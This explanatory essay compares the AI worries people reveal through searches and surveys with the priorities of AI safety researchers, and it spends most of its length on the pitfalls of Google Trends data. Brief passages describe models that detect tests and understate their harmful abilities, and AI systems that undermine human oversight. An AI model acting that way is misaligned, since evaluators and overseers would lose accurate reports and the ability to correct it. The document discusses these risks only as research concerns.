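# What people search for about AI, and how it compares with what AI safety researchers prioritise

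## What is being compared?

Many of the questions people type into search engines about artificial intelligence (AI) are personal. People in the United Kingdom search Google for "Will AI take my job" hundreds of times a month, according to *The UK's most searched fears about AI, revealed by new search data*, an analysis by the marketing firm Vendo Digital that ran as sponsored content in *The Independent*. AI safety researchers tend to ask different questions, such as how to tell whether an AI model (the trained program behind a chatbot or similar product) is deceiving the people who evaluate it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes among its priorities tests that still work when a model can detect the test and may understate its harmful abilities.

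The job question is an example of a lay concern, a worry about AI among people without professional expertise in it, as far as their searches, questions and survey answers show. The question about deceptive models is part of the expert safety agenda, the risks and research problems that people working on AI safety treat as most important.

The gap is less clear-cut than these two examples suggest. Vendo Digital also found "is AI dangerous" among the frequent British queries. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, including unemployment.

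### Alignment, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and the model can learn the wrong thing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence commissioned by governments, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. A system is "misaligned" if its goals conflict with what people intended, though the report's glossary leaves open whether those people are the developers, the users, a community or society as a whole.

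Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes very large-scale harm, including mass death or human extinction. Researchers set the threshold differently. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than US$100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. These thresholds differ greatly in severity, since a single severe hurricane can cost US$100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be equivalent. An expert who gives a risk a 10% chance of "catastrophe" under this definition may therefore be thinking of a financial crash rather than mass death.

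Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The official wordings differ here too. The safety report uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which seems to include a failure that engineers could fix a day later.

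Misalignment alone does not cause loss of control, as the misaligned but harmless coin-collecting agent shows. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues argue that severe loss of control would require a system that can undermine oversight, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time.

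### Attention, worry and priority

"Concern" can mean attention (what people look up), worry (what they say troubles them) or priority (what they want someone to act on first). The political scientists Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018) separated attention from worry in *The importance of salience*, their study of whether American states pass more climate policy when the public cares more. They measured attention with Google Trends, Google's public tool for tracking the popularity of searches, and used opinion polls to measure how serious a problem people thought climate change was. They kept the measures separate because people can look something up out of curiosity without being worried about it, and people who take no interest in politics will still voice some concern if a pollster asks.

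People can search less about an issue without worrying less about it, as seems to have happened with climate change during the pandemic. Web searches for "climate change" soared after Greta Thunberg's speech at the United Nations in September 2019. By the following summer, searches about environmental issues had dropped to new lows, according to the University of Colorado's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020). But Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed a panel of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about the climate had shrunk.

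Those two results come from different populations, so on their own they don't prove much. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) offers a closer comparison because it tracked both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention and worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The study measured attention through self-reports, Twitter and news coverage rather than searches. Applying this pattern to AI is a guess, because climate change had been in the news for decades by 2020 and opinions about AI may be less settled.

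Priority is harder to measure than worry because it requires people to choose among problems. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. This open question measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks among everything a person thinks is important, without a reminder. Pollsters can also name a risk and ask how much it bothers people. This measures prompted concern and usually produces a higher figure.

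Search data can sometimes replace the open question. Mellon (2014), in *Internet search data and issue salience*, compared weekly Google searches in the United States with Gallup's "most important problem" poll, and found that searches could measure the salience of fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism, but did less well on other issues. Answers to the open question also depend on its wording. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe cite work showing that global warming and the environment come top when pollsters ask about the most serious problem facing the world in the future, an answer that the usual question about the nation largely misses.

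An invented example shows how much the three can differ in one person. Marta runs the payroll for a builders' merchant in Leeds. Her attention shows in the two searches she has made about AI in the past month. She searched "will AI take my job" after a salesman demonstrated new software to her manager, and she looked up how to turn off the AI summaries in her email. If a survey interviewer asked what troubles her about AI, she would describe the phone call in which a stranger used a copy of her nephew's voice to ask her mother for money. She has never searched for anything about it because she already knows what happened. If the interviewer then read out a list of risks that included human extinction, she would say she was "somewhat concerned", though she had not thought about it before that afternoon. Asked what the government should deal with first, she would say hospital waiting lists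 or, among AI problems, the fake nude pictures going round her daughter's school.

Marta's answers are all true, but researchers who saw only her searches would put her in the jobs category, while those who saw only her responses to the list of risks would count her among the people who worry about extinction.

Real surveys about work show a milder version of the same thing. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The samples and wording differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, but much of the gap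 probably comes from what each poll asked. Pew asked people to predict the effect on jobs across the country, while Gallup asked whether they worried about their own, and someone can expect fewer jobs overall without fearing for theirs. Neither figure shows which concerns people would put first.

### Four kinds of evidence

Before search data became widely available, researchers studying long-term public opinion about AI often had to use newspapers. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, drawn from 30 years of *New York Times* articles. They measured the amount of coverage, its mood and its specific fears separately, and these followed different trends. Coverage rose steeply from 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three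 to one throughout, but the share of AI articles that raised fears about loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level.

This method's weakness is that it measures what journalists choose to cover. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe criticise newspaper counts in general for this, arguing that editors choose stories for novelty and conflict, so the counts track what media and political elites find important. Searches, chatbot conversations and survey answers come directly from the public, though each leaves a good deal out.

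| Evidence | What it records | Who is in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | A score from 0 to 100 for a term's share of all searches, relative to its own peak | An anonymised sample of searches on one search engine | The number of searches, the reason for them, and anything too rare to score |
| Keyword volume | An estimate of how many times people search for a phrase in a month | People who use Google in the chosen country | Who searched and why; often, other wordings of the same question |
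| Query log | What individual users typed into a search engine or chatbot | Users of one company's products | Everyone else, and any worry that never becomes a request |
| Survey | Answers to questions that a researcher wrote | A sample of people, whether or not they search or use AI | Whatever the questionnaire does not ask, and what people do when nobody is asking |

The OECD's AI observatory publishes charts of search indexes. Its method note, *Google Trends Data*, states that these indexes measure "public interest" in a topic, which is closer to attention than to worry. The note also warns against comparing one country's curve with another's, because each is scaled to its own peak.

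Vendo Digital's figure for "will AI take my job" is a keyword volume from Google's tool for advertisers. The firm set the tool to exact match, which limits the count to that wording. A search for "is AI going to replace accountants" would be counted under another phrase or not at all. Even so, hundreds of searches a month is a small number in a country of nearly 70 million people, and it is weak evidence of what the British as a whole fear.

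Google's first report on AI and the economy drew on 15 million anonymised interactions with its Gemini products from more than 150 countries, according to TechNews' *Google 最新研究* (2026). These include calls from other companies' software, so some entries may not be questions typed by a person. Even a chatbot log this large leaves out people who distrust AI enough to avoid it.

Surveys can reach that person if the sampling is good, but its quality varies a lot. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) recruited its 212 public respondents, most of them European, through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people take each other's surveys. Volunteers like these probably care more about AI than the average person.

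### Which experts?

The expert side of the comparison also depends on who is in the sample. "Experts" may mean AI researchers in general, the smaller number who work on alignment and catastrophic risk, or those who study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

Most surveys that compare experts with the public use AI researchers in general as their experts. Loakman and Lin let people identify themselves as academics or industry professionals in AI, then dropped those who rated their own knowledge below three out of five, which left 76. They describe a larger 2024 survey by Pew, whose experts were more than 1,000 people living in the United States who had published on AI. Neither survey required its experts to have worked on safety, so a specialist in machine translation could qualify and may have thought no more about loss of control than a member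 of the public has. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard book talk, takes its benchmark for the probability of disaster from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. General samples may also miss the people who work most closely with the most advanced systems. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed AI researchers about machine consciousness, calls for separate research on the people building frontier models.

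The priorities of researchers on alignment and catastrophic risk are easier to find in documents than in polls. The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who work for AI developers, government safety institutes, universities and campaigning or research groups. It shows what a large group could agree to sign, which may differ from what its members would say in private. It also ranks research problems, and a serious harm can need little new research. The Consensus says that the science of dealing with sexual images of children is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. Marta's first priority within AI, the fake pictures at the school, is close to this. Experts could fully agree with her about how bad it is and still want the next research grant to go to a different problem.

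The third group often works under the label "responsible AI". *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of the public, recruited eight of these experts to agree on what had gone wrong in each of its invented scenarios. Eight experts are enough to check a questionnaire, but too few to represent the field.

The choice of expert group can affect whether public and expert priorities appear to differ. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those broader subjects to other bodies, including a United Nations panel. Someone who compared public worries about privacy with the 2026 edition would find little on the subject, and might mistake this division of work for a lack of concern among experts.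 Experts would seem to share the same worry if the comparison used the list that Saeri and colleagues gave their panel, which includes loss of privacy.

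## How does a search become a number?

Google Trends reports a search index rather than the number of searches, and the index can fall while the number of searches rises. Keyword volumes are counts that Google has averaged and rounded.

### From a sample to a score

Google Trends draws on a random sample of searches, because Google handles billions a day, too many to process for each chart. It drops repeat searches by the same person within a short period. It also filters out searches with apostrophes and other special characters, so "who's responsible if AI goes wrong" may not count. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, reviewed 360 studies that relied on the tool. They emailed Google to ask how it draws the sample and got no reply.

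Google then divides the searches for a term by all searches from the same place and time. Last, it scales the results so that the highest share in the chosen period becomes 100:

index at time t = 100 × (q_t/Q_t) / max over s of (q_s/Q_s)

Here q_t is the number of searches for the term at time t, and Q_t is the total number of searches at that time. The second half of the formula is the term's largest share of all searches at any time s in the period.

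Suppose people search for a term 1,000 times in January, out of 1 million searches in total. In June they search for it 1,500 times, out of 2 million. The term's share of all searches has dropped from 0.1% to 0.075%. January is the peak and scores 100, so June scores 75, even though searches for the term grew by half.

This matters for AI because Google's total number of searches is growing. In a company blog post, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, Mohan (2026) says queries are at an all-time high and attributes this mainly to the search engine's new AI features. The number of searches about a particular AI worry could therefore be rising even if its line is flat.

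Google rounds each score to a whole number. It shows a 0 when too few people searched for a term to pass a privacy threshold, which Google keeps secret. A zero therefore means missing data. *Google search data for psychological scientists* (Moon and Barlev, 2026) explains that the lowest real score is "<1", for a term that passed the threshold but was tiny compared with its peak. The highest point always gets 100, so a term near the threshold can seem to swing between 0 and 100 when its popularity has hardly changed. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that one-off spikes in rare terms may be only noise.

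### Terms, topics and comparisons

Users of Google Trends can enter a search term or pick a topic. A term covers every search that contains its words, in any order and with other words around them. "AI risk" can therefore include searches by people who want a computer opponent for the board game Risk, and "AI safety" can include searches by people shopping for cameras that monitor building sites for accidents.

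A topic groups searches that Google judges to be about the same thing, including misspellings and translations. This makes topics useful for comparisons across languages, but Google does not publish what goes into them. Hölzl and colleagues compared a topic with the single keyword of the same name and found that the topic sometimes scored lower, which should be impossible if the topic includes the keyword. Related topics can also be ambiguous. The OECD had to remove Adobe Illustrator, a drawing program that shares the initials AI, when making the charts of AI searches described in *Google Trends Data*.

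Scores from separate requests, like the curves for two countries, are not comparable because each set is scaled to its own peak. If one chart shows "AI job losses" at 100 and another shows "AI alignment" at 100, each term is at its peak, but the charts don't show which was more popular. Entering both terms in one request puts them on the same scale. But Google accepts at most five terms at a time, and rounding can reduce the less popular ones to 0. *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series* (2020) gives an example comparing Bavarian towns, in which the least popular, Arnstorf, scores 0 throughout.

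Researchers work around this by including the same item, called an anchor, in every request. To compare interest in abortion across all 50 American states, Moon and Barlev made 13 requests, each with Arizona and up to four other states, then rescaled the results so that Arizona's peak was the same in all of them.

The same arithmetic works for search terms. In an invented example, "AI job losses" peaks at 100 in one request, where the anchor term peaks at 50, and "AI alignment" peaks at 20 in another, where the anchor peaks at 100. Halving every score in the second request makes the anchors match and lowers the peak for "AI alignment" to 10, a tenth of the peak for "AI job losses". Anyone who says that the public searches more about jobs than about alignment needs to either rescale the scores this way or put both terms in a single request.

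### The same request on a different day

Google draws a new sample of searches every day at midnight UTC, according to *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025). Until then, the same request returns the same numbers, so repeating a download on the same UTC day doesn't show whether another sample would give a different result.

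Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, downloaded Google Trends data for "GDP Growth" on different days, always for the period from January 2009 to January 2019. Identical downloads would have had a correlation of 1, but the correlation was as low as 0.496 for Brazil and 0.516 for the United States. One of the three Brazilian downloads peaked on a different date from the others. The correlation between the average of seven downloads and the average of seven others was higher, at 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States.

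Data for popular terms is much more consistent. Moon and Barlev downloaded American data on six days for searches containing "I'm sad" and for the broader topic of sadness, then measured how well the downloads agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect. Series without any zeros averaged 0.95, those with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than half zeros averaged 0.06, which makes them useless. Counting the zeros is therefore a quick check on any chart. The index for "ChatGPT" probably has few zeros almost everywhere, while the one for "AI loss of control" may well have too many in a small country.

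The day researchers download the data can also change a study's conclusions. *Reliability of Google Trends* examined searches in Italian regions during the pandemic and found that their correlation with COVID-19 infections changed substantially with the day of collection. Only 26 of the 360 studies (7%) that Hölzl and colleagues reviewed used more than one sample to guard against this.

Averaging does not help when Google changes its method. *Infodemiologists Beware*, which used a version of the data that Google offers to health researchers, documents a sampling change that made figures from 1 January 2022 onwards incomparable with earlier ones. The public tool marks a change to its data collection on the same date. ChatGPT was released eleven months later, so a chart of interest in AI "before and after ChatGPT" that starts in 2020 includes the break. Data quality may have worsened since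 then. In the flu-related series that Djorno and colleagues were tracking, the number of zeros rose by 40% at the start of 2024.

### Keyword volume

Keyword volumes come from Keyword Planner, Google's tool for advertisers, which by default averages a phrase's monthly searches over the past year. A phrase that gets 12,000 searches in one month and none in the other eleven has the same average as a phrase that gets 1,000 every month.

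The tool also reports search volumes in steps. Advertisers who spend little may see only a wide band, such as 100 to 1,000 searches a month. Others see a single number, rounded to values such as 590, 720 and 880. A few extra searches may be enough to move the reported average from 590 to 720, which looks like growth of 22%. Vendo Digital's finding that Britons search "will AI take my job" hundreds of times a month is about as precise as such data allows.

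Keyword Planner merges close variants, so a singular and its plural, or a phrase and its misspelling, usually have the same combined figure. Adding these figures together counts the same searches more than once.

But the tool does not merge different ways of asking the same question. Suppose people search 1,000 times in a month to find out whether AI will take their jobs. Two hundred of those searches use the words "will AI take my job". The other 800 name an occupation or an employer, in 160 wordings searched five times each. The tool would report about 200 searches for the familiar phrase and probably nothing for the rest, since it does not show phrases with very low volumes, according to Google's *Use Keyword Planner*. A table of the top fears about AI would then include only about a fifth of the searches about job loss.

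The undercount is worse for worries without a standard wording. Fear of losing a job to AI has a stock phrase, but each father who thinks a chatbot is making his son withdrawn has to come up with his own wording. Google also often withholds results in sensitive categories such as health and finance, so a missing figure for searches about AI therapy could reflect its advertising policy rather than a lack of interest.

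### The jump of June 2025

On 5 June 2025 the index for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose sharply. It stayed high for 58 days, then dropped on 2 August to its earlier slow upward trend. Campaigners and researchers would like to know the cause, because a lasting rise in public interest in the safety agenda would matter to them.

One forum writer noticed that interest in AI risk had reached a record and, after comparing searches, attributed about 70% of the peak to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had posted antisemitic messages that July and called itself "MechaHitler". The incident may explain the highest point, but it happened on 8 July, more than a month after the initial jump, so it cannot explain the start. It doesn't explain the end either, because interest in a scandal usually fades over days or weeks, and this line dropped suddenly. The writer also considered the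 White House's AI Action Plan as a cause, but that came out even later, on 23 July.

A European Commission consultation on the rules for high-risk AI systems fits the start better, but not perfectly. It opened on 6 June, one day after the jump, and closed six weeks later, about two weeks before the drop. It was also aimed at selected stakeholders, who would have had to search a great deal to produce the jump. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August, which should have given people in the industry more reason to search.

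The sharp edges look more like a change in measurement. Google Trends has had such faults before. In November 2023, Moon and Barlev noticed that nearly every term they examined had spiked or collapsed on 30 October. These changes disappeared when they repeated the requests on later days. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal*, an undated post by a firm that sells search data, describes identically shaped surges across unrelated keywords in the middle of one October. But a fault of this kind should affect many subjects at once, and the reports about summer 2025 concern two phrases about AI. Checking whether searches for "food safety" or "credit risk" moved on the same dates would help test this explanation.

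Automated searching could also explain the pattern. Software that searched for a fixed list of phrases every day would produce a plateau, with a steep rise when it was switched on and a steep fall when it was switched off. Because these phrases are so uncommon, it would not need to send many queries. This explanation seems to match the shape best, but the shape is the only evidence for it, and the cause remains unknown.

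Researchers could download the data again on several days. If the plateau disappears, the fault was probably in Google's sampling or scaling. If it remains, they could check whether searches for related phrases such as "is AI dangerous" also rose, since people who become interested in a subject word their questions in many ways, while a simple script repeats itself. Until someone runs these checks, the jump is poor evidence of a surge in public interest.

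### Searches made by software

Google acknowledges that some automated searches get into Google Trends. In one version of its help page, it says the data can reflect them, while in another it says this happens "in very rare cases". Google sometimes leaves these searches in on purpose, because filtering them out would show the people responsible that it had detected them.

Both versions exclude searches made by Google's own AI features, which are AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions like a chatbot. AI Mode splits a question into subtopics and, in Google's words, sends "a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf". The marketing agency Assertive Media, which quotes that description, suspects that some of these queries are counted anyway. It points to the worldwide index for "seo" (search engine optimisation, the agency's own trade),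 which rose sharply to a record in 2025 and 2026 after changing gradually for two decades. The rise is unusual enough to question, but it does not show that Google is counting its AI features' searches.

Google's exclusion covers only its own products, so searches by other companies' AI tools could still be counted. In August 2025 the investor Chris Camillo claimed that a single research request to an AI app could set off hundreds of Google searches. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that he had not published his method and that nobody had verified his tests. Camillo had also bet on a fall in the share price of Google's parent company, but even he thought that such queries were a small share of all searches.

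There is better evidence that software inflated the counts in Google's Search Console, which shows website owners how often their pages appear in search results. Marketing firms spent months trying to explain why these appearances were rising while clicks were not, and many blamed AI Overviews. After Google stopped supporting a setting in the web addresses of its results pages, North Star Inbound's *Content Caffeine #51*, a marketing newsletter, concluded that bots that check where websites rank had polluted much of the data. So professionals who look at search data every day had mistaken software for people. Google Trends samples queries and has its own filters, so its error could be quite different in size.

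Because the index is a share of all searches, automated searches spread evenly over all subjects would hardly change it. They distort it when they cluster on a few phrases, and phrases about AI are likely targets, since companies now use software to monitor how AI search tools describe them. Automated searches on other subjects could also lower the index for a worry that only humans search for, because they increase the total.

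### Questions that move to chatbots

People also ask chatbots questions, which neither Google tool counts. OpenAI claimed in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many searches as Google, but Dellinger (2026), in *ChatGPT Claims to Have Achieved 20% of Google's Search Volume*, describes how loosely the company defined a search. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, said the figure covered "search-like queries", basically anything people would once have taken to a traditional search engine. Asked to be more specific, he said that a search is any question for which the user goes to the web. Fry gave no count, so Dellinger took 20% of an estimated 16 billion daily Google searches to get about 3.2 billion a day for ChatGPT.

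Fry's two definitions can give very different totals. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a word means might once have used Google, but ChatGPT can answer without looking anything up. Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* reports on a study by the marketing software company Semrush, in which ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. Dellinger, by contrast, assumed that most prompts now lead to a web search.

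Earlier estimates started from OpenAI's figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, but differed because the firms counted different shares of those prompts as searches. Stox, of the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, counted 65% of ChatGPT use as search and estimated its search volume at about 12% of Google's. Peec AI, which sells data on how brands appear in AI answers, used research that classed 24% of prompts as seeking information, and got 4.3%. According to Search Engine Land's *Google is still 210x bigger than ChatGPT in search*, Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro counted only 66 million search-like prompts a day, which is about 0.5%. ChatGPT has grown since then, so the 2026 figure should be higher, but growth doesn't explain why the 2025 estimates differ by a factor of about 25. Most of these firms make their money from search marketing, so they have an interest in how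 large the shift to AI search appears.

*People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) cites an estimate by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. It also cites other research that finds people are making fewer searches. Both can be true if people use Google for some questions and a chatbot for others.

The effect on search data depends on which questions people take to chatbots instead. If worries about AI move at the same rate as everything else, keyword volumes fall but the index stays the same, because searches for the term and total searches shrink in proportion. If they move faster, the index falls too, even though people are asking about AI as much as before. Faster movement seems plausible for questions about AI, since someone who already has ChatGPT open may ask it whether it will take their job. Search data doesn't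 include what people ask chatbots, which would have to be studied through conversation records.

Even questions that stay with Google are becoming harder to count. AI Mode has passed a billion monthly users, according to Mohan, and its queries more than doubled every quarter in its first year. According to Google's help page, Google Trends excludes the searches that AI Mode makes internally, but the page does not explain how Trends treats the question the user typed. AI Mode questions are on average three times as long as traditional searches, and longer questions are less likely to be worded identically. Keyword Planner accepts phrases of at most ten words, so an analyst could not use it to look up "Should I retrain if my company is buying AI software that does payroll", which has thirteen.

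## When does a search show that someone is worried?

A search is good evidence of worry when few people would have any other reason to type it. Most searches about AI don't meet that standard. "Is AI dangerous" could come from a frightened parent or from a pupil with an essay due, and Google counts both the same way.

### The case for search data

People type things into a search engine that they would not tell an interviewer. They are usually alone, nobody has asked them a question, and they have no one to impress. Typing a query also takes a little effort, which suggests at least some interest, whereas a survey respondent can claim a concern just by ticking a box.

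An early comparison shows how much people hold back when asked about their searches. In 2001 the search engine AltaVista showed random users a pop-up survey about what they were looking for, and about one in ten answered. *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) reports that fewer than 1% of the searches by people who answered had sexual content, compared with about 12% of all queries in AltaVista's log.

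In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate*, the best-known study to use this candour, Stephens-Davidowitz (2014) examined how many votes Barack Obama lost because of racial prejudice. Surveys struggle to measure this because people hide racist views. For 196 American media markets (areas that share local television stations), he calculated the share of Google searches from 2004 to 2007 that contained a common slur against Black people. He used searches from before 2008 so that dislike of Obama himself could not drive them. He then compared Obama's vote in each area with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004.

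Obama fell further short of the vote share predicted from Kerry's result in areas where these searches were more common. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice reduced Obama's share of the national vote by 4.2 percentage points in 2008 and 4.0 points in 2012, compared with what it would have been if every area had been as tolerant as the most tolerant ones. Estimates based on surveys were between a third and two thirds as large.

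The New Republic's *Study: Racism Cost Obama Millions of Votes. Unlikely* objected that Democrats had been losing ground in the South and Appalachia, where such searches are common, since long before Obama ran, and that many liberal candidates would have produced a similar map. Stephens-Davidowitz reports that his result holds after he controls for long-term trends in Democratic voting. He also found no significant link between the searches and changes in the Democratic vote in House elections. These findings answer much of the objection, but his data describe areas rather than individuals, so they don't strictly prove that the people who typed the slur were the ones who rejected Obama, as Moon and Barlev point out.

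The slur is a good measure because hardly anyone types it for an innocent reason. About a quarter of the searches also contained the word "jokes", and most rap lyrics spell the slur differently, which Google counts separately.

A search term that many people use for unrelated reasons can still help to compare places. Stephens-Davidowitz found that the share of searches containing "God" explains 65% of the variation between American states in belief in God, even though the top such search is for the video game *God of War*. Gamers presumably make up a similar share of every state, so they raise all the figures by about the same amount. Searches for "will AI take my job" might likewise show where people worry most about their jobs, even if half of those searching are only curious, but they could not show how many people are worried.

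The candour of searches is also less of an advantage when the subject is AI, because few people are ashamed to tell a pollster that AI worries them. Candour probably matters for narrower subjects, such as how much someone confides in a chatbot.

### Other reasons to search

A rough formula helps to show what can go wrong when someone reads a number of searches as a number of worried people:

searches in a month = W × p + C

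Here W is the number of people with a particular worry, p is the average number of searches each makes about it a month, and C is the number of searches by everyone else. Anyone who treats the total as a measure of W assumes that C is small and that p is the same for every worry.

C, which includes homework, journalism, shopping and curiosity, can be large and can jump overnight. Moon and Barlev found that British searches on the topic of boredom rose to more than ten standard deviations above the mean on 5 June 2023, when the answer to the word puzzle Wordle was "ennui". An earlier spike, in March 2020, seems to reflect real boredom, because it came with searches such as "bored during lockdown" and people also reported more boredom in YouGov surveys. A hit film about a murderous robot could similarly increase searches for "killer AI" even if people were no more worried about AI.

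Google also influences what people type by suggesting ways to finish a query. Mellon warns in *Making Inferences About Elections and Public Opinion Using Incidentally Collected Data* that researchers can easily confuse the design of a platform with the behaviour of its users. Someone who types "will AI" and accepts the suggestion "take my job" adds to the count for that phrase, even if they had meant to ask something else.

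Sorting queries by purpose can help narrow down people's reasons for searching. Broder, who had worked at AltaVista, proposed three categories that search researchers still use. People make navigational queries, such as "american airlines home", to reach a particular site. They make informational queries, such as "Scoville heat units", to find facts they expect to be on some page. They make transactional queries to reach a site where they can do something, such as shop or download a file.

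The table sorts six AI queries this way. The people in it are invented.

| Query | Broder's category | Someone worried who might type it | Someone else who might type it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT login" | Navigational | A copywriter checking whether it can do her work | A regular user |
| "International AI Safety Report" | Navigational | A listener alarmed by a radio item about it | A civil servant who needs a reference |
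| "is AI dangerous" | Informational | A father whose daughter talks to a chatbot every night | A pupil with an essay due |
| "will AI take my job" | Informational | A translator who has just lost two clients | A journalist writing about popular searches |
| "free AI detector" | Transactional | A student afraid of a false accusation | A blogger reviewing the tools |
| "AI image generator" | Transactional | An illustrator looking at what her clients could use instead | A parent making a party invitation |

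Broder's categories help set aside queries like "ChatGPT login", where nearly everyone wants to reach the site. They help less with informational queries, which include most direct questions about AI's dangers, because a worried father and a pupil both want information.

Even sorting queries by purpose is uncertain. Broder estimated that 39% of queries were informational based on the survey, and 48% based on reading 400 queries from the log. Jansen, Booth and Spink, in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used software to classify more than 1.5 million queries and put the share above 80%. The different samples may explain part of this gap, but anyone working from a log has to guess people's purposes from a few words. Broder called such inferences "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

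### Checks against newspapers and polls

Researchers can test whether searches measure concern by comparing them with something else thought to measure it. Ripberger (2011), in *Capturing Curiosity*, compared Google searches about health care, global warming and terrorism with how much *The New York Times* covered each subject. The two measures agreed across all three subjects, and Ripberger concluded that searches are a valid measure of public attention. This is weak evidence about worry, though, because searches would also follow the newspaper if people were just looking up what they had read.

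Polls are a better benchmark because they record what people say matters to them. In Mellon's method, the researcher first asks whether a search term looks plausible, then reads the searches behind it, and finally checks whether its search volume rises and falls with poll results. The second step catches misleading terms such as "jobs", which may pick up interest in a film about Steve Jobs.

In the United States, only five of the 20 terms that looked plausible passed both later steps. Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, had applied the same checks in Spain, where five of 12 terms passed, and in the United Kingdom, where 14 of 39 did. An analyst who picks a plausible phrase about AI and skips the checks is therefore using a method that failed more often than it worked in all three countries.

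Fuel prices and the economy were among the four issues on which American searches matched Gallup's poll, possibly because both swung widely between 2004 and 2010, the years Mellon studied. Searches and poll answers can only be correlated over time if they change, so a widespread but steady worry could fail this test. AI could also fail if only a few people named it as the country's biggest problem, because researchers would have little poll data to compare with the searches.

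Searches about unpleasant feelings have matched survey answers better. Moon and Barlev describe work by Foa and colleagues (2022), who compared British searches about emotions with what people told YouGov. Searches about most of the negative emotions they tested followed the survey answers closely, with a correlation of 0.85 for boredom, but none of the searches about positive emotions did. Moon and Barlev suggest this is because people go to Google when they have a problem. Sad people may look for a therapist, but happy people have no reason to look up happiness, and searches for it seem to have more to do with birthday greetings.

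This is encouraging for measuring worry, because worry is also unpleasant. But people know when they are bored or sad, and the British researchers could check the searches against frequent surveys.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

A search measure can also work in early tests and fail later. Google Flu Trends tried to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came from doctors' reports and typically arrived about two weeks late. Ginsberg and colleagues (2009) said in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* that searches could cut the delay to about a day.

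The researchers tested how well each of 50 million queries tracked the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness. They then combined the 45 best queries and fitted a model to the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's across nine regions.

Among so many queries, some were bound to match by coincidence or because they also peaked in winter. Searches for "high school basketball" were among the 100 best matches, and the team left them out of the model. In 2009 the system missed the swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the normal flu season, and Google revised the model. But from August 2011 the new version overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

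Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms that winter, but it can't explain two years of errors. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by researchers who had documented the problem, attributes part of it to changes in Google's search engine. Google began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in illness. In *Mistaken Analysis*, Lazer (2014) says the underlying mistake was assuming that the relationship between flu searches and flu would stay constant. In terms of the formula, p and C had changed, but the model treated every extra search as a sign of more illness.

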